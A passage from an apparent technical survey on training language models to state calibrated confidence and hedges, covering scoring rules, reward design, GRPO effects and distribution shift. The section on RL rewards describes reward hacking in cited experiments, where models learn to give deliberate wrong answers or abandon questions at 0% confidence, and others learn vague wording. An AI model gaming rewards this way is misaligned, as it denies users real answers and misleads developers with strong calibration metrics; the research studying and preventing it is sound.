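A tester could also define a hedging phrase by the model's own record instead of by how human readers interpret it. If the model's answers containing "I think" are right 80% of the time, the tester would treat "I think" as 80% confidence for that model. This works only if the model uses the phrase consistently.

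Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested the consistency of 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They measured a model's internal confidence in a sentence as the share of additional sampled answers that didn't contradict it. They set each phrase's value to the average internal confidence of the sentences containing it. GPT-5's phrase values differed from its internal confidence by an average of 0.11 on new questions from the same set and 0.26 on questions from other sets. All 13 models did worse on other sets, though some only slightly.

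For most models, the phrases ranked in a similar order from one set to another, largely because unhedged sentences counted as a separate phrase. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the average rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Whether such a model hedges at all is therefore more informative than which hedge it uses, and a conversion table fitted on one task may not work on another.

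Researchers call a hedge faithful if it matches the model's internal confidence, whether or not the answer is right. A model that makes the same mistake every time can state it without hedging and still be faithful. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that current leading models score 0.5 to 0.7 on a common measure of faithfulness. The measure scores each claim as 1 minus the gap between how sure the wording sounds and the model's internal confidence, then averages the scores with equal weight for each confidence level. A model that states everything without hedging scores 0.5, while one that always sounds 50% sure scores 0.75, so the measure can reward indiscriminate hedging.

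Hedging seems to help readers mainly when the hedges fall on wrong answers. In a small experiment from *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people worked with an AI partner that was sometimes wrong. When the researchers added hedges to exactly the wrong turns, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. When they instead used the AI's own uncertainty to place the hedges, 13 of the 42 fell on correct turns. Acceptance then fell by 16 points on the wrong turns that were hedged and by 18 points on correct turns, though neither drop was statistically significant.

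### Which claim the hedge covers

As with a stated percentage, the right strength for a hedge depends on how much of the answer it covers. If a biography makes ten independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being right, a hedge on each claim should express 90% confidence, but a single hedge on the whole biography should express only about 35%, the chance that all ten are right. If the claims are instead all right or all wrong together, because the only doubt is whether the system has the right person, the hedge on the whole biography should also express 90%.

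It can be unclear which claims in a sentence a hedge covers. A model trained by Band and colleagues wrote that it was 75% confident that Rory Byrne had been a chief designer for "teams like Ferrari and McLaren". Byrne designed cars for Ferrari but not for McLaren. A grader who splits the sentence into two claims would count one right and one wrong, while a grader who judges it as a whole would probably mark it wrong.

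Scoring each claim separately also lets the system lower its average loss by choosing easy claims. Ten claims that each have a 70% chance of being right, stated with 70% confidence, have an average expected Brier loss of 0.21. Adding ten obvious truths stated with certainty halves the average to 0.105 without telling the reader anything new. The same trained model often ended its paragraphs with such safe remarks, for example that it was certain a classic tale was beloved by generations of readers. In a test on biographies, an earlier version of the model got a larger share of its claims right than a model trained for accuracy did, which Band and colleagues attribute to its claims being less precise.

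### Scoring the forecasts that readers make

Band and colleagues avoid both problems by scoring what a reader can predict from the text:

1. Take a trivia question with a known answer and turn it into a request for a paragraph on the subject.
2. Have the model write the paragraph.
3. Give a reader the paragraph and the original question, and ask for the probability of each possible answer. The reader must rely on the paragraph and ignore any other knowledge.
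4. Apply the log score to the probability given to the right answer.

A hedged answer can be scored by having a reader turn it into a probability for the claim being tested, then scoring that probability against the answer key. Extra safe remarks don't improve the score unless they help the reader with the question. Because the strictly proper rule scores the reader's forecast, the best wording depends on the audience. If readers take "probably" to mean 55%, a model with a 70% chance of being right will score better on average with a stronger word that they read as closer to 70%.

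To train Llama 2 7B this way, the researchers first taught it to express confidence. They sampled eight paragraphs per request and had another model, Claude 2, merge them into one, with hedges that reflected how many of the eight made each claim. They then trained Llama to imitate the merged paragraphs. In the second stage, Llama wrote new paragraphs and received the log score as a reward. Two smaller programs simulated the reader. One listed the possible answers, and the other gave each a probability. Since the second program could have given every answer 100%, the reward included a penalty whenever the probabilities didn't add up to 1. Band and colleagues prove that the combined reward is strictly proper if that penalty is large enough.

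Human readers then made forecasts on about 1,000 questions using the models' paragraphs. Their expected calibration error was 0.404 with paragraphs from a model trained only for accuracy, 0.163 after the first stage of the new method, and 0.116 after the second. Accuracy was about 60% for both the accuracy-trained model and the final one. Most of the improvement therefore came from teaching the model to report how often its own drafts agreed, and the scoring rule added a smaller gain. The final model's readers gave a wide range of probabilities that followed accuracy closely, so its low error didn't come from hedging everything equally.

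These results are weaker evidence about words such as "probably", because most of the trained model's hedges were percentages. The researchers also chose their readers through tests with deliberately unambiguous examples, and later dropped the five of fifteen whose judgments often disagreed with Claude's. That is a reasonable way to remove careless workers, but it also removes people who interpret hedges differently. The experiment shows that a scoring rule can improve confidence statements inside long text when readers largely agree on what the statements mean.

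### A confidence figure for each sentence

Another solution is to keep the number and attach it to a small piece of text. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained models to write a figure from 0 to 10 after every sentence. A fact-checking model compares each sentence with reference material, such as a Wikipedia page, and gives it a factuality score *f* between 0 and 1. With the stated figure rescaled to *c*, also between 0 and 1, the reward for the sentence rises with

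f ln c + (1 − f) ln(1 − c)

This is the log score when *f* is 0 or 1. The full reward averages this score over the sentences and adds smaller rewards for qualities such as informativeness. Without these additions, a deliberately false sentence tagged 0 would earn the maximum reward. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses this weakness of calibration rewards in general.

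Zhang and colleagues also had each method rate the same text, so that no system could gain by writing easier sentences. The table shows Llama-3-8B's results on three sets of topics. The last column measures how well the ratings rank sentences from the first set by factuality, with 1 being a perfect ranking.

| Method | Brier loss, WildHallu | Brier loss, biographies | Brier loss, PopQA | Rank correlation, WildHallu |
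|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 0.108 | 0.209 | 0.217 | 0.09 |
| LUQ (agreement among repeated answers) | 0.145 | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.57 |
| Imitating checked figures | 0.091 | 0.166 | 0.180 | 0.51 |
| Log-score reward | 0.057 | 0.085 | 0.113 | 0.57 |

Training with the log score greatly reduced the Brier loss, but on WildHallu it ranked the sentences no better than LUQ. Much of its advantage over LUQ there is in calibration, so recalibrating LUQ's agreement scores might have closed part of the gap. The trained model still takes far less computation to use, because it writes its confidence figures along with the text. In a speed test with another model, this approach was about 20 times faster than LUQ.

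When factuality is scored as a fraction, the confidence figure can reflect partial truth as well as uncertainty. If half of a sentence is true, the best report is 5, even for a model that knows which half. A model with no idea whether a single claim is true should also report 5. A reader can't tell these cases apart, so sentences with several claims need splitting if the difference matters. The figures also depend on the fact-checker, because the reward trains the model to predict that checker's verdict.

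In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train a model to give each sentence a figure that matches its internal confidence. Another language model then rewrites the text with hedges that suit each figure and the intended audience. A developer can score the figures before the rewrite and change the wording later without retraining. Human judges preferred the rewritten hedges to those of the strongest rival method in 96% of comparisons on average, for qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. Those judgments don't show whether readers can recover the original figure. If 0.7 becomes "probably" and readers disagree about what the word means, the extra loss of 0.015 returns.

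### What happens when raters supply the reward

Many developers train language models on preferences instead of answers checked for correctness. Human or AI judges choose the better of two replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If judges tend to choose replies without hedges, this training can remove hedges that a proper scoring rule would reward.

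People do seem less critical of assertive text. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that crowdworkers were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers. But emphasis did not raise scores in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), where a reward model gave plain statements an average of 4.03, statements with expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements even less. Human choices also slightly favoured plain text over emphatic text, so the researchers concluded that raters were biased against uncertainty, not towards certainty. Both biases may affect readers in much the same way, because readers can take a plain statement as certain. Band and colleagues' readers took unhedged paragraphs that way, so their calibration error on those paragraphs almost equalled the share of wrong answers.

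The bias persists in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every model tested scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the right answer contained a hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

AI judges can have the opposite bias. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a set of preferences between image descriptions rated by GPT-4V. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred replies contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. Some of the counted expressions, such as "suggests", may describe an image's mood rather than express doubt, but a model trained on these preferences could still learn to hedge as a matter of style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models also favour vague statements more than people do. A model could therefore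 learn to avoid errors by being vague, without saying that it is unsure.

Fixed bonuses and fixed penalties for hedging are both mistakes, because they ignore the chance that the answer is wrong. Suppose readers take a plain answer as 100% confidence and "probably" as 70%. The Brier score then favours "probably" whenever the answer's true chance of being correct is below 85%. A rater who always penalises hedging favours the plain answer even at 55%, and one who always rewards it favours "probably" even at 99%.

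*One Bias After Another* proposes a better order: plain right answers first, then hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers and plain wrong answers. Its correction to the reward models moved their scores towards this order. The order agrees with the Brier score, but when to hedge depends on the sizes of the gaps between the scores for plain and hedged answers. In the example, a hedge loses 0.09 if the answer is right and gains 0.51 if it is wrong, which gives the 85% threshold. If the two gaps were equal, hedging would help only when the answer was more likely wrong than right. A developer who trains on preferences should therefore measure both gaps, using plain and hedged versions of answers already known to be right or wrong.

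## Training a model on a scoring rule

The usual way to train a model on a scoring rule is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from the scores of its own replies. These scores are rewards, so higher is better.

### The training loop

One round of training has four steps:

1. The model answers a question several times and states a confidence figure after each answer.
2. A grader compares each answer with a key and marks it right or wrong.
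3. A formula turns the mark and the confidence figure into a reward.
4. An update changes the model's parameters so that replies with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest less likely.

Developers repeat this over thousands of questions. Where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This correctness reward is 0 for a wrong answer whether the model states 99% or 10% confidence, so the update does not push the model toward the lower figure.

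In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on mathematics problems with a correctness reward. Its accuracy rose from 44% to 71%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.472 to 0.199. Accuracy and ECE add up to about 0.91 both before and after training. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence therefore stayed at about 91%, and ECE fell only because accuracy rose towards it.

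### Why a proper score alone fails

A proper score, such as the Brier loss with its sign reversed, would work as the reward if the answers were fixed. But during training the model also chooses the answer, so it can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence.

If an answer has a chance p of being right, the best expected reward under this scheme is −p(1 − p), which is −0.24 at 60%. Writing "Unknown" with 0% confidence earns 0. The update therefore favours giving up over an honest attempt whenever the model is less than certain. The log score has the same problem: at 60%, an honest attempt earns −0.673 on average and giving up earns 0.

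Tan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, with each of these scores alone. After training, its accuracy was below 0.1% on all four question sets. Two other small models, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B, declined to answer more than 90% of the questions after the same training. The training would have looked very successful to a developer who checked only the calibration measures.

### Adding a reward for being right

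The remedy is to pay for correctness too. Let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let the reward be z − (q − z)², which is correctness minus the Brier loss. Its expected value is

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the model gets its highest expected score, p², by honestly reporting q = p. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A deliberate error scores at most 0, which is never more than p².

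Damani and colleagues proved this result and named the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. In their experiments, models trained with RLCR were about as accurate as models rewarded only for correctness. Averaging the threshold scores for abstention gives the same reward as RLCR.

The guarantee depends on how heavily the Brier loss counts. If the developer doubles its weight, the best expected reward becomes

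p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. On any question that the model would probably get wrong, a deliberate error with 0% confidence now pays better than an honest attempt. With a weight of k, the same thing happens below p = (k − 1)/k, so a weight of 4 would make it worth giving up on everything below 75%.

Subtracting the log loss from correctness has the same fault, with a break-even point of about 65%. The next table gives the best expected reward for an honest attempt. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0 in every column.

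| Chance of being right | Minus Brier loss alone | Correctness minus Brier | Correctness minus 2 × Brier | Correctness minus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Giving the log loss a smaller weight lowers its break-even point but can't remove it. At p = 0.001, an honest report has an expected log loss of about 0.0079, nearly eight times the expected gain from being right, and the ratio keeps growing as p shrinks. So whatever the weight, an honest attempt at a hard enough question loses more than it gains on average.

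### Conditions for a reward that can't be gamed

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards are safe in general. Write f(q) for the reward for a right answer at confidence q, and g(q) for the reward for a wrong one. In slightly simplified form, their conditions are:

- p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0 for every p, so that a small change to an honest report gains nothing.
- As q rises, f never falls and g never rises.
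- f(0) ≥ g(0), so that at the bottom of the scale a right answer pays at least as much as a wrong one.

To see why these are enough, take the best expected reward, V(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p). Its slope is

V′(p) = f(p) − g(p) + p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = f(p) − g(p)

because the first condition removes the last two terms. By the second condition, the gap between f and g is smallest at zero confidence. If it isn't negative there, it isn't negative anywhere, so a better chance of being right never lowers the reward.

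Developers are more likely to break the third condition than the others. Under correctness minus the Brier loss, a right answer at 0% confidence scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong one, so the reward only just meets the condition. Doubling the Brier loss lowers the right answer's score to −1, and subtracting the log loss instead lowers it to minus infinity, so both of those rewards fail.

The log score can still be used safely in practice. Tan and colleagues gave it a weight of about 0.19 and set a minimum confidence report of about 0.5%. Even at that minimum, a right answer receives a slightly higher reward than a wrong one, so the model never gains by answering wrongly on purpose. Accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained only on correctness.

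### Deliberate errors in practice

HotpotQA is a set of questions that require a model to combine facts from several supplied texts. Tan and colleagues trained on a modified version with two of the texts removed at random, which left some questions without the evidence they needed. These are the accuracies of Qwen2.5 3B after training with different rewards:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
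|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Minus Brier loss alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the Brier loss eliminated about a sixth of the correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. This roughly matches the algebraic prediction for a model that gives up on a question when its estimated chance of success is low. The log version, which has a higher break-even point, eliminated more correct answers at every level of difficulty.

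Tan and colleagues hand-picked three questions from the last step of the double-Brier run that show the pattern. The model attempted each question eight times. On the first, it named the same company every time, with 60% or 70% confidence. On the second, it gave up six times with 0% confidence and guessed "Hog" twice, with 60% and 70% confidence. On the third, it gave up all eight times.

Models don't always learn to exploit the loophole during training. On the original HotpotQA, which keeps all the texts, both faulty combinations left accuracy within about a percentage point of correctness-only training, but on a set of difficult mathematics problems, both drove the same model's accuracy to almost zero. Gemma 4 E2B kept its accuracy on the modified HotpotQA when trained on correctness minus the log loss. Stable accuracy with one model and one set of questions is therefore weak evidence that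 a reward is safe, and comparing f(0) with g(0) takes only a minute.

"Unknown, 0%" is arguably a good reply to a question with missing evidence, and better for many users than a guess. The grader in these experiments counted every refusal as a wrong answer. A developer who wants the model to give up below some threshold t could set the weight to 1/(1 − t), which puts the break-even point at t. But this reward gives a refusal the same score as a false answer with 0% confidence. The developer can control which of the two the model learns by marking refusals separately from errors.

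### Rewards that lean one way

Some safe rewards penalize overconfidence more than over-hedging, and others do the reverse. Tan and colleagues arranged them in a family. The table gives the expected reward a model loses by reporting 90% or 50% when its chance of being right is 70%. A correct answer reported with 100% confidence earns 1 under each reward.

| Reward | Lost by reporting 90% | Lost by reporting 50% |
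|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

For a stated confidence q, the hybrid gives a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It behaves like the log score near 100% confidence, but both rewards are zero at zero confidence, so the model has no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. The two numbered rewards come from formulas with an adjustable setting, here 4, that controls how skewed they are.

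All of these rewards except correctness only are strictly proper, so under any of the others a model that knew its exact chance of being right would report it. A reward's lean matters when the model can't report that chance exactly. In the experiments, models trained with rewards towards the top of the table were generally more overconfident than those trained with rewards towards the bottom, as the theory predicts.

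Rewards that favoured caution lowered accuracy. On the easiest of the difficult mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 3B was right 53.1% of the time after correctness-only training, 53.2% with Overconfidence-4, 51.1% with correctness minus Brier, and 33.1% with the hybrid. None of these rewards encourages deliberate errors, so the drop must have another cause. Tan and colleagues suggest that a heavy penalty on confident errors pushes the model towards low-confidence replies early in training. Those replies are less often right, so the model has fewer right answers to learn from. ECE and the Brier loss mostly stopped improving around Overconfidence-4, so a reward that leans mildly towards overconfidence may achieve most of the calibration gain with little loss of accuracy.

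*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) claims more generally that maximizing accuracy and minimizing calibration error pull the parameters in conflicting directions. This is consistent with the proof for correctness minus the Brier loss, which shows which replies earn the most reward but not how training reaches them. Some interference during training is to be expected, because under correctness minus Brier a right answer at confidence q earns 2q more than a wrong one at the same confidence. At 10% confidence the difference is only 0.2, compared with 1 under a correctness reward, so the training signal is weakest on the questions where the model most needs to improve.

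### Training the figure separately from the answer

Another way to prevent deliberate errors is to stop the confidence score from rewarding the choice of answer. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) have the model write its answer first. They then treat the answer as part of the question and use a clipped log score to train only the confidence figure that follows, an integer from 0 to 10. The model therefore isn't rewarded for choosing a worse answer. This is close to what the classical proofs assume, which is that the forecaster can't influence the event.

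The rescaled reward runs from −1 to 1, and a reply in the wrong format gets −3, so the model can't gain by withholding its confidence figure. The answer and the figure aren't completely separate, because the same parameters produce both. Training the model to report the figure could still change the answers by accident, but it gives the model no incentive to make them worse.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* trains reasoning and confidence together but gives each its own reward. According to Fan and colleagues, the confidence reward is the negative of the absolute distance between the stated confidence and a target. The target combines whether the reply is correct with the share of correct answers among all replies to that question. This is a version of the linear rule, which Tan and colleagues point out isn't proper. Suppose 60% of the replies to a question are right, one reply has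 a 70% chance of being right, and the target weights the two components equally. The target is then 0.8 if that reply is right and 0.3 if it is wrong. Because 0.8 is more likely, reporting 80% gives the highest expected reward.

A third route does without sampled confidence figures. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use the probability that the model gives to each figure from 0 to 100 just before it writes one. Their loss is the average Brier loss over those probabilities:

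loss = Σ πᵢ (z − i/100)²

where πᵢ is the probability of writing the figure i. If a model has a 70% chance of writing 90 and a 30% chance of writing 50, and its answer is wrong, the loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.642. Ordinary fine-tuning can reduce this loss directly, without estimates of the model's true chance of being right. The researchers prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the figure closest to that chance.

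The results varied a lot between models, even with the same proper loss. On HotpotQA, ConfTuner cut the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.480 to 0.041 and that of Ministral-8B from 0.677 to 0.103, but Qwen2.5-7B improved only from 0.631 to 0.421 and was still badly overconfident.

### How the update can undo a proper rule

Propriety depends on average rewards, so an update that changes the rewards before averaging them can destroy it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), one of the most common methods, destroys it by dividing by the group's standard deviation. The same division cancelled the threshold penalties described earlier.

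Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and a group consists of two replies, one forecasting 80% and the other 90%. The reward is the negative log loss.

| Outcome | Chance | Reward for 80% | Reward for 90% | After GRPO, for 80% | After GRPO, for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.8 | −0.223 | −0.105 | −1 | 1 |
| Event doesn't happen | 0.2 | −1.609 | −2.303 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.500 | −0.545 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

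Before the division, the honest forecast has the higher average reward because its rare large gain outweighs its frequent small losses. The division makes every gain and loss the same size, so the forecast that scores higher more often now has the higher average. A forecast of 90% scores higher than the honest one four times in five. By the same reasoning, 99% beats 90%, so the reports keep rising. The Brier score gives the same adjusted rewards in this example, so using it does not prevent the rise.

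Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this effect in two experiments. In the first, a minimal simulated model had to learn the chance of an event in each of 20 categories. After training with GRPO, it reported 1%, the lowest figure available, for every category with a true chance below one half, and 99%, the highest, for every category above it. In the second, they trained Qwen3-4B on results from laboratory experiments to predict whether disabling a particular gene would have a strong effect on cells.

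| Update method | ECE, simulation | ECE, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Two other common update methods, RLOO and PPO, do not divide by the standard deviation. A developer could easily miss the problem, since the accuracy column barely changes between a calibrated model and a wildly overconfident one.

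These were forecasts of outside events, where every reply in a group faces the same outcome. When a model rates its own answers, a group usually contains both right and wrong ones, and the differences between them account for much of the standard deviation. This should weaken the distortion, but it can return in full whenever all the replies give the same answer. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation has no drawback, and Tan and colleagues left it out of their experiments.

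The update method may matter more than the choice of scoring rule. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained a model to state, at each step of a task in a simulated online shop, its confidence that the whole task would succeed. Six different confidence rewards, including the improper linear rule, gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, too close to rank. The AUROC was 0.56 without any confidence reward. With the reward held fixed, RLOO reached 0.80 and 0.88 in two runs, while GRPO reached only 0.61 and 0.68. AUROC measures only ranking, so these results don't show whether the linear rule pushed the model's stated confidence to extremes. They do suggest that almost any confidence reward is enough to teach a model which attempts are likely to fail.

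### Figures the model never tries

Untrained models rarely state low confidence figures, as noted earlier, so reinforcement learning has few chances to reward them. Wang and colleagues worked out how much this slows learning. Let πᵢ be the probability that the model writes figure i, uᵢ the expected reward for that figure, and J the average reward over all the figures. If ηᵢ is the internal score that determines πᵢ, then

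∂J/∂ηᵢ = πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

Training pushes a model towards a better confidence figure in proportion to the probability the model already gives that figure. For example, a model might write either 95% or 50% on questions where its true chance of being right is 50%. If it writes 50% half the time, the Brier reward pushes the probability of writing 50% up with a strength of 0.051. If it writes 50% only 2% of the time, the strength is 0.004, about 13 times less, although this model is much further from honest reporting. ConfTuner's loss avoids the randomness of sampling, but it has the same gradient and therefore the same slowdown.

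Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of correctness minus the Brier loss. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise, and the model kept using only a few different figures for each question. It had learned to change how often it gave each figure, which can correct average confidence without separating right answers from wrong ones. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

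Training still raised the model's average AUROC across eight mathematics tests from 0.72 to 0.82. Wang and colleagues describe an update that includes GRPO's division, so some of the remaining overconfidence may come from that division rather than from the shortage of low figures.

In some runs that Tan and colleagues discarded, average confidence got stuck near 10% for hundreds of steps while accuracy improved. The model often expressed high confidence in its written analysis just before reporting 10. It had probably treated the 0–100 scale as 0–10, and the reward for lower figures then reinforced the mistake. Most repeat runs didn't have the problem.

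The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole scale before reinforcement learning begins:

1. The model answers each training question 50 times, which gives a success rate for the question.
2. Each reply gets a target figure halfway between that success rate and its own mark of 1 or 0. If the success rate is 60%, right replies get 80% and wrong ones 30%.
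3. The developer draws equal numbers of replies for each target figure, because 61% of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1.
4. The model learns to imitate these replies. It learns the confidence figure from all of them, but the reasoning and the answer only from the right ones.

The targets for a question average to its success rate (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%), so a model that couldn't tell its good replies from its bad ones would learn to report that rate. Balancing the figures in the third step weakens this guarantee, but the researchers found calibration remained comparable.

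These are the results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over the eight mathematics tests:

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.719 | 0.332 | 0.344 |
| Correctness reward | 64.2% | 0.732 | 0.311 | 0.315 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.799 | 0.173 | 0.142 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 65.3% | 0.824 | 0.144 | 0.145 |
| CalibSFT, then correctness minus Brier | 67.2% | 0.863 | 0.128 | 0.086 |
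| Rewarding Doubt | 65.6% | 0.811 | 0.155 | 0.169 |
| CalibSFT, then Rewarding Doubt | 67.6% | 0.870 | 0.129 | 0.143 |

Replacing the correctness reward with one that includes the Brier loss more than halved the Brier loss, and CalibSFT then reduced it by another ninth. CalibSFT also improved calibration and discrimination for the other three confidence-training methods in the comparison. One of these, the method from *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, uses an improper reward, but without CalibSFT its ECE was 0.122, lower than that of correctness minus Brier. In Fan and colleagues' mathematics tests, its ECE was higher, at 0.217 compared with 0.159 for correctness minus Brier, so neither reward is clearly better.

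CalibSFT lowered the ECE of correctness minus Brier by 0.055 on a scale with 101 possible values, but by only 0.006 on a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 9. AUROC rose by a similar amount on both scales.

### Reading confidence from the output probabilities

Fan and colleagues avoid written figures altogether. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, one standing for high confidence and one for low. After the model has answered and analysed its uncertainty, a program reads the probabilities of the two tokens and computes

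c = P(high) / (P(high) + P(low))

The result can take any value between 0 and 1, and it is the same each time the program reads it from the same reply. A written figure can vary between samples, which raises the expected Brier loss. Training is also more direct because c is a smooth function of the parameters, so the developer can calculate how each parameter affects the squared error without waiting for the model to produce a better figure.

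Part of the advantage is available without retraining. Fan and colleagues took the model trained with a correctness reward and replaced its stated figure with an average of the digits it might have written, weighted by their probabilities. On mathematics, this raised its AUROC from 0.775 to 0.864, so the model's output probabilities held information about its errors that was lost when it wrote a single figure. Miao and Ungar found something similar inside other models. Averaging barely changed the ECE, which went from 0.199 to 0.192, and correcting the overconfidence took training.

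The full method did well when a system answered only the questions it was most confident about. In mathematics, the most confident half of CREDO's answers were 98.6% correct, compared with 95.2% for correctness minus Brier and 92.7% for the correctness reward. On programming problems, the figures were 88.5%, 80.9% and 79.7%. CREDO also allowed 372 different cut-offs in mathematics, compared with 15 for correctness minus Brier. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reading probabilities, because CREDO also changes how the model learns its answers. It gives extra weight to replies whose outcome was surprising given c, and removing that feature lowered accuracy.

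The model never writes CREDO's number, so it isn't a confidence report in the sense used so far. A developer with access to the output probabilities can display the number next to the answer, but a user who has only the text can't obtain it.

CREDO trains c towards a mix of the reply's own mark and the share of right answers among all the replies to the question, rather than towards that reply's own chance of being right. With an even mix and eight replies per question, if the model gets a question right half the time, the best value of c is 72.5% for a reply with a 90% chance of being right and 27.5% for one with a 10% chance. The loss therefore rewards over-hedging on the model's better attempts and overconfidence on its worse ones. Fan and colleagues accept this bias because the mixed target varies less from reply to reply. When they used each reply's own mark alone, which removes the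 bias, ECE on programming problems improved, but accuracy and the Brier loss were better with the even mix.

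## Checking confidence reports under distribution shift

Developers train and calibrate confidence reports on one set of questions, but users ask different ones. Any difference between the two sets is a distribution shift. A strictly proper scoring rule favours honest reports on scored questions, but it gives a system no reason to hedge on the rest.

### Why a good score may not carry over

Suppose a test contains several kinds of question. For each kind, let w be its share of the test, p the system's chance of being right and q the confidence it reports. The expected Brier loss over the whole test is

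Σ w[(q − p)² + p(1 − p)]

If a kind of question never appears on the test, its weight w is zero, so a system's confidence reports on those questions don't affect its score. Two systems could each be right on 60% of such questions while one reports 60% confidence and the other 99%, and this difference wouldn't affect their test scores. Training on the score changes parameters that also affect reports on unfamiliar questions, but the scoring rule doesn't determine whether those reports get better or worse.

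A system is less likely to be right on harder questions in a familiar subject, but it may have signs that they are hard, such as getting stuck while working through them. In a new subject or language, these signs can stop predicting errors, because the system may reach a wrong answer as easily as it reaches a right one in a familiar subject.

Answers are also harder to check in ordinary use than in tests, which tend to use questions a program can mark. For one of their training sets, Damani and colleagues kept only maths problems with numerical answers. Many everyday questions can't be marked by a program, so a developer may never learn how often the system gets them wrong.

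### What a shift costs

A model that reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time has an expected Brier loss of 0.09. If it still reports 90% on harder questions, where it is right only 60% of the time, its loss rises to 0.33. An honest report of 60% would give a loss of 0.24, so 0.09 of the new loss is avoidable. The log loss rises from 0.325 to 0.984, of which 0.311 is avoidable.

The harder questions account for 0.15 of the 0.24 rise in Brier loss, and the unchanged confidence accounts for the other 0.09. A worse score on new questions therefore doesn't prove that calibration has failed.

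Now suppose that 20% of the questions are hard. If the model can't tell which ones, its best single report for all questions is its average accuracy, 0.84. If it can tell, it should report 0.9 on the easy questions and 0.6 on the hard ones. The last column gives the loss if the share of hard questions later rises to 50% and the reports stay the same.

| Reports on easy and hard questions | Loss, 20% hard | Loss, 50% hard |
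|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.1380 | 0.2100 |
| 0.84 and 0.84 | 0.1344 | 0.1956 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.1200 | 0.1650 |

Lowering every report to 0.84 reduces the loss by only 0.0036. Recognizing the hard questions reduces it by another 0.0144, four times as much. A model that recognized only half of the hard questions, with no false alarms, could still reduce the loss to 0.128.

A model that recognizes hard questions also stays calibrated when the proportion of hard questions changes. When half of the questions are hard, the model that reports 0.84 for every question is right only 75% of the time and becomes overconfident, although each kind of question is as difficult as before. The reports of 0.9 for easy questions and 0.6 for hard ones are still calibrated.

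### When the size of the shift is unknown

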